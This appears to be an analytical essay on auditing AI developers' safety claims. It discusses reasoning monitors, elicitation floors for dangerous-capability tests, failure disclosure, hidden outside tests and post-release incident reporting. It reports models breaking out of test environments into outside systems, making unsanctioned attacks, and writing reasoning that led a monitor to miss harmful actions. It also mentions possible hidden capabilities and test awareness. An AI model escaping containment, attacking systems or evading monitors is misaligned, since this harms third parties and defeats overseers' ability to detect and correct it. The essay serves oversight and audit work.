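An auditor who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google cites this case as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a related mistake, a technical error that gave the reward code access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The error made the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, though it does not show that the model learned to hide anything.

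Mythos 5 poses a different problem because its reasoning was written openly but reached the wrong conclusion. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In the replays, models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model, so a monitor that relied on explicit mentions of harm would have missed the other attacks.

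An auditor should start from what the agent did, such as the accounts it created and the files it sent, and use its reasoning only to help explain those actions. The auditor should also ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning, since only the developer can answer that. If the answer is unknown, a lack of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence of safety than if training is known to have done neither.

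### A minimum effort in dangerous-capability tests

Run rules could require a minimum effort to elicit an agent's abilities, much as SPEC's rules limit tuning. A developer that claims its agent can't carry out a certain attack would have to test it with safeguards off, allow a stated number of attempts, train it on a few correct demonstrations, and show how the score changed as the budget grew. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the developer could report it only as a lower limit on the agent's ability. Refusals and runs that ended at a technical limit would count as untested.

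Such a floor would make weak tests visible, but skill is hard to put into a rule, and a developer could meet every requirement with a poor harness. The rule would work better if an outside team could try to beat the developer's result and earn a bonus for succeeding. The bonus would break the usual rule that an evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings, so the developer would have to pay it through a third party, and another tester would have to confirm the result.

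More elicitation also makes the test more dangerous, as the July incident showed. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its hacking exercises, and it used simulations for its later tests. Simulations are safer but less convincing. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% result may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. A safety claim should therefore come with a description of the test conditions.

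### Disclosing failures

A full disclosure report for a safety claim should list every failure and every run that the tester left out. A developer that deletes the only three failures from 300 runs lowers its measured failure rate from 1% to zero. For a coding benchmark, by contrast, an auditor mainly needs to check the successes.

A developer's report of failures is also more believable than a report of none, since developers have little reason to invent failures. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* nine days later.

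The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed those from a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

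Finding all four again is only mildly reassuring, because a search that catches just 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic could have measured the search better by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search caught. An auditor could ask for the same check and choose the fakes, so that the developer wouldn't know what they looked like.

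### Outside testers with hidden tests

Hidden tests protect a safety claim against a developer training its model on the test, intentionally or not. UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is a good example. Before OpenAI released the model, the institute tried it on simulated hacking exercises and found that it made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). OpenAI had no obvious reason to advertise that comparison.

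Access is the weak point of outside testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute did test the model later, and the model attacked in only 0.3% of runs, so on this test customers lost little. But nobody outside the company could have relied on that result at release.

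Some outside reviews involve no testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its safety case on a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It acknowledges that those capabilities, and the models' awareness of tests, might be greater than the company believes. METR staff reviewed part of this argument in October. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot detect test runs that Anthropic left out of the report.

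METR's investigation of the four incidents goes further, because its agreement with Anthropic lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees give it confidential information. This access suits safety claims better than a fixed checklist does, because the investigator can follow up on things nobody thought to list.

Developers can train against scenarios like those the institute has described, so the institute would need new ones for each major release, along with a few old ones to keep the results comparable.

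### Reporting incidents after release

Even good tests are too small to find rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses, a test with 300 runs has a 0.3% chance of showing it. A million real uses would produce about ten cases. Computer benchmarks don't have this problem, because a buyer can measure a database's disappointing performance on the first day.

Reports are useful only if somebody notices the failure. At the institute, security staff were watching for unusual traffic, and a careful maintainer read the code. Many companies that use agents have neither. A developer that receives no reports may have a safe agent or inattentive customers. It should therefore publish how it looks for incidents, how many it found, and roughly how many uses it examined, so that readers can calculate a rate.

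Developers also need a reason to report. Legal penalties for false statements about severe risks may discourage a developer from denying an incident it knows about, but they can also discourage it from looking for incidents. Requiring developers to search, and treating them more lightly for incidents they find and report promptly, would reduce that problem. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search even though it had no such duty, but by then Anthropic's fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about half a year.

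This is a workable way to correct an overly optimistic safety claim when the harm can be repaired, but it doesn't help with irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen. For irreversible harm, the developer has to rely on tests before deployment, even though a few hundred clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand.
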